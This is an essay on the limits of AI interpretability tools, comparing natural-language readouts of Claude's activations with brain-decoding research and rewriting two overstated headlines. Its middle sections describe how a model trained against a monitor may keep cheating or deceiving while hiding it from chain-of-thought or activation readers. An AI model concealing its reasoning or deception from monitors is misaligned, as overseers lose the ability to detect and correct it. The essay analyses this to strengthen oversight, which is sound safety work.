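The paper recommends that researchers state which behaviour they are explaining, on what inputs, and whether they are claiming a cause or only describing a pattern. They should report how well the explanation fits, how much it varies with different data or settings, and any other explanations that fit equally well. They should compare their result with a suitable control, such as random weights, shuffled labels or a partly trained copy of the network. Many of these controls take little compute because they don't require retraining the model. The paper exempts exploratory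 work, which seems reasonable as long as researchers don't present exploratory results as established.

It would be a good experiment to train an NLA on a network with random weights. The activations would still contain some information about the words in the text, so the verbaliser could probably learn to name a few of them. Its warm start would also have taught it to write as if describing what a model is thinking about. If its descriptions still sounded like thoughts, then that would be no evidence that the descriptions of Claude's activations are accurate when they sound the same way.

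### A perfect recording without an answer key

The closest thing neuroscientists have to the random network is the scan of the dead salmon. They also can't repeat an experiment under identical conditions. When a person sees a photograph a second time, the first viewing can affect their response, and both the brain and the scanner add different noise each time. AI researchers can rerun a model on the same input with only one activation changed, so any difference in the output must come from that change.

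This largely answers Ritchie and colleagues' objection. If swapping one word for another inside Claude changes its answer to match, the information affected what Claude did. But outsiders can run such experiments only on open models, which may work differently from Claude.

Brain-decoding researchers can compare a decoder's output with the photograph they showed or the story they played, but AI researchers have no equivalent when a thought doesn't appear in the model's text.

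Researchers can plant a hidden motive in a model and test whether a tool finds it, as Anthropic did in its auditing game. Like asking someone in a scanner to imagine a rehearsed story, this gives researchers a known answer to check the tool's output against. But a motive that arises by accident during training may be harder to find than a planted one. If a tool found nine out of ten planted motives, nobody could conclude that it finds 90% of the accidental ones, because nobody knows how many of those there are.

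Changing a model's activation can show that something in it affects the answer, but that doesn't mean an English description of the activation is correct.

Predictions about a model's behaviour are easier to check than claims about its thoughts, because behaviour leaves a record. Researchers can write down what a readout implies the model will do, then count how often the model does it. NLAs did poorly when Karvonen and colleagues ran a test of this kind.

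### What would it mean for a model to cooperate?

A person in a scanner can stop a decoder from working by moving or thinking about something else. A model has no control over whether anyone records its activations, and nobody asks for its consent. But the developer controls its training, which affects how much can be read from those activations.

If a developer penalises a model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. A monitor that reads only the text may not be able to tell which happened. Developers can also reward a model for reasoning that helps a reader predict its output.

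Activations could have the same problem. Suppose a developer trains a model until an NLA's output no longer mentions deception. The model may have become more honest, or it may now represent deception in a way the NLA doesn't detect. It would be safer to keep some tools out of training and use them only for checking.

Telling a model to hide a thought seems to work less well than training it to. People in the Texas experiments defeated the decoder by silently naming animals, whereas Claude couldn't keep a forbidden topic from showing up in the J-lens. Training could also make a model harder to read without anyone trying to hide anything, if it made more of the model's behaviour automatic.

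Tools also need new tests when the model changes. The Texas decoder produced nonsense when the researchers trained it on one person and used it on another, and an NLA is similarly specific to one model and usually to one layer. A tool's success on last year's model is only modest evidence that a new version will work on this year's.

Ienca distinguishes a person's mental privacy, which protects against exposure, from their cognitive liberty, which protects against manipulation and other interference. Altering someone's thinking to make it easier to read would raise concerns about both. Developers routinely alter models, but this could wrong a model only if it has interests of its own. The more immediate concern for anyone relying on the readout is that a model may be readable because of its developer's choices, and later choices could make it less so.

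### Two headlines, rewritten

An accurate headline should use a verb that fits what the researchers did and identify the source of the content, such as a picture on a screen. The line beneath it can cover the training data, the generator's contribution, and the accuracy compared with guessing.

Landymore's headline about Brain-IT was "New AI Can Figure Out What You're Thinking About". A better version would be:

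> AI uses brain scans to redraw photos people are looking at
>
> Each new person has to spend about an hour in a scanner looking at pictures. An image generator fills in much of the detail and sometimes gets the subject wrong. In a computer test, the redrawn image was closer to the right photo than to another one 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The new headline is only two words longer. It changes "thinking about" to "looking at", and it changes "you" to "people" because the system doesn't work on a reader who has never been in the scanner.

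The Next Web's headline about the J-lens was "Anthropic built a tool that reads Claude's unspoken thoughts". It could have been:

> Anthropic tool finds unwritten words that affect some of Claude's answers
>
> When researchers swapped one word for another inside the model, its answer changed to match in 40% of trials in one test and 70% in another. The tool shows only single words and misses much of what Claude computes. Outside researchers got mixed results with a different model.

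"Unwritten words" describes what the lens displays, and "affect" is justified because swapping those words changed Claude's answers. If Anthropic had only listed the words, an accurate headline could not have said that they affect Claude's answers.
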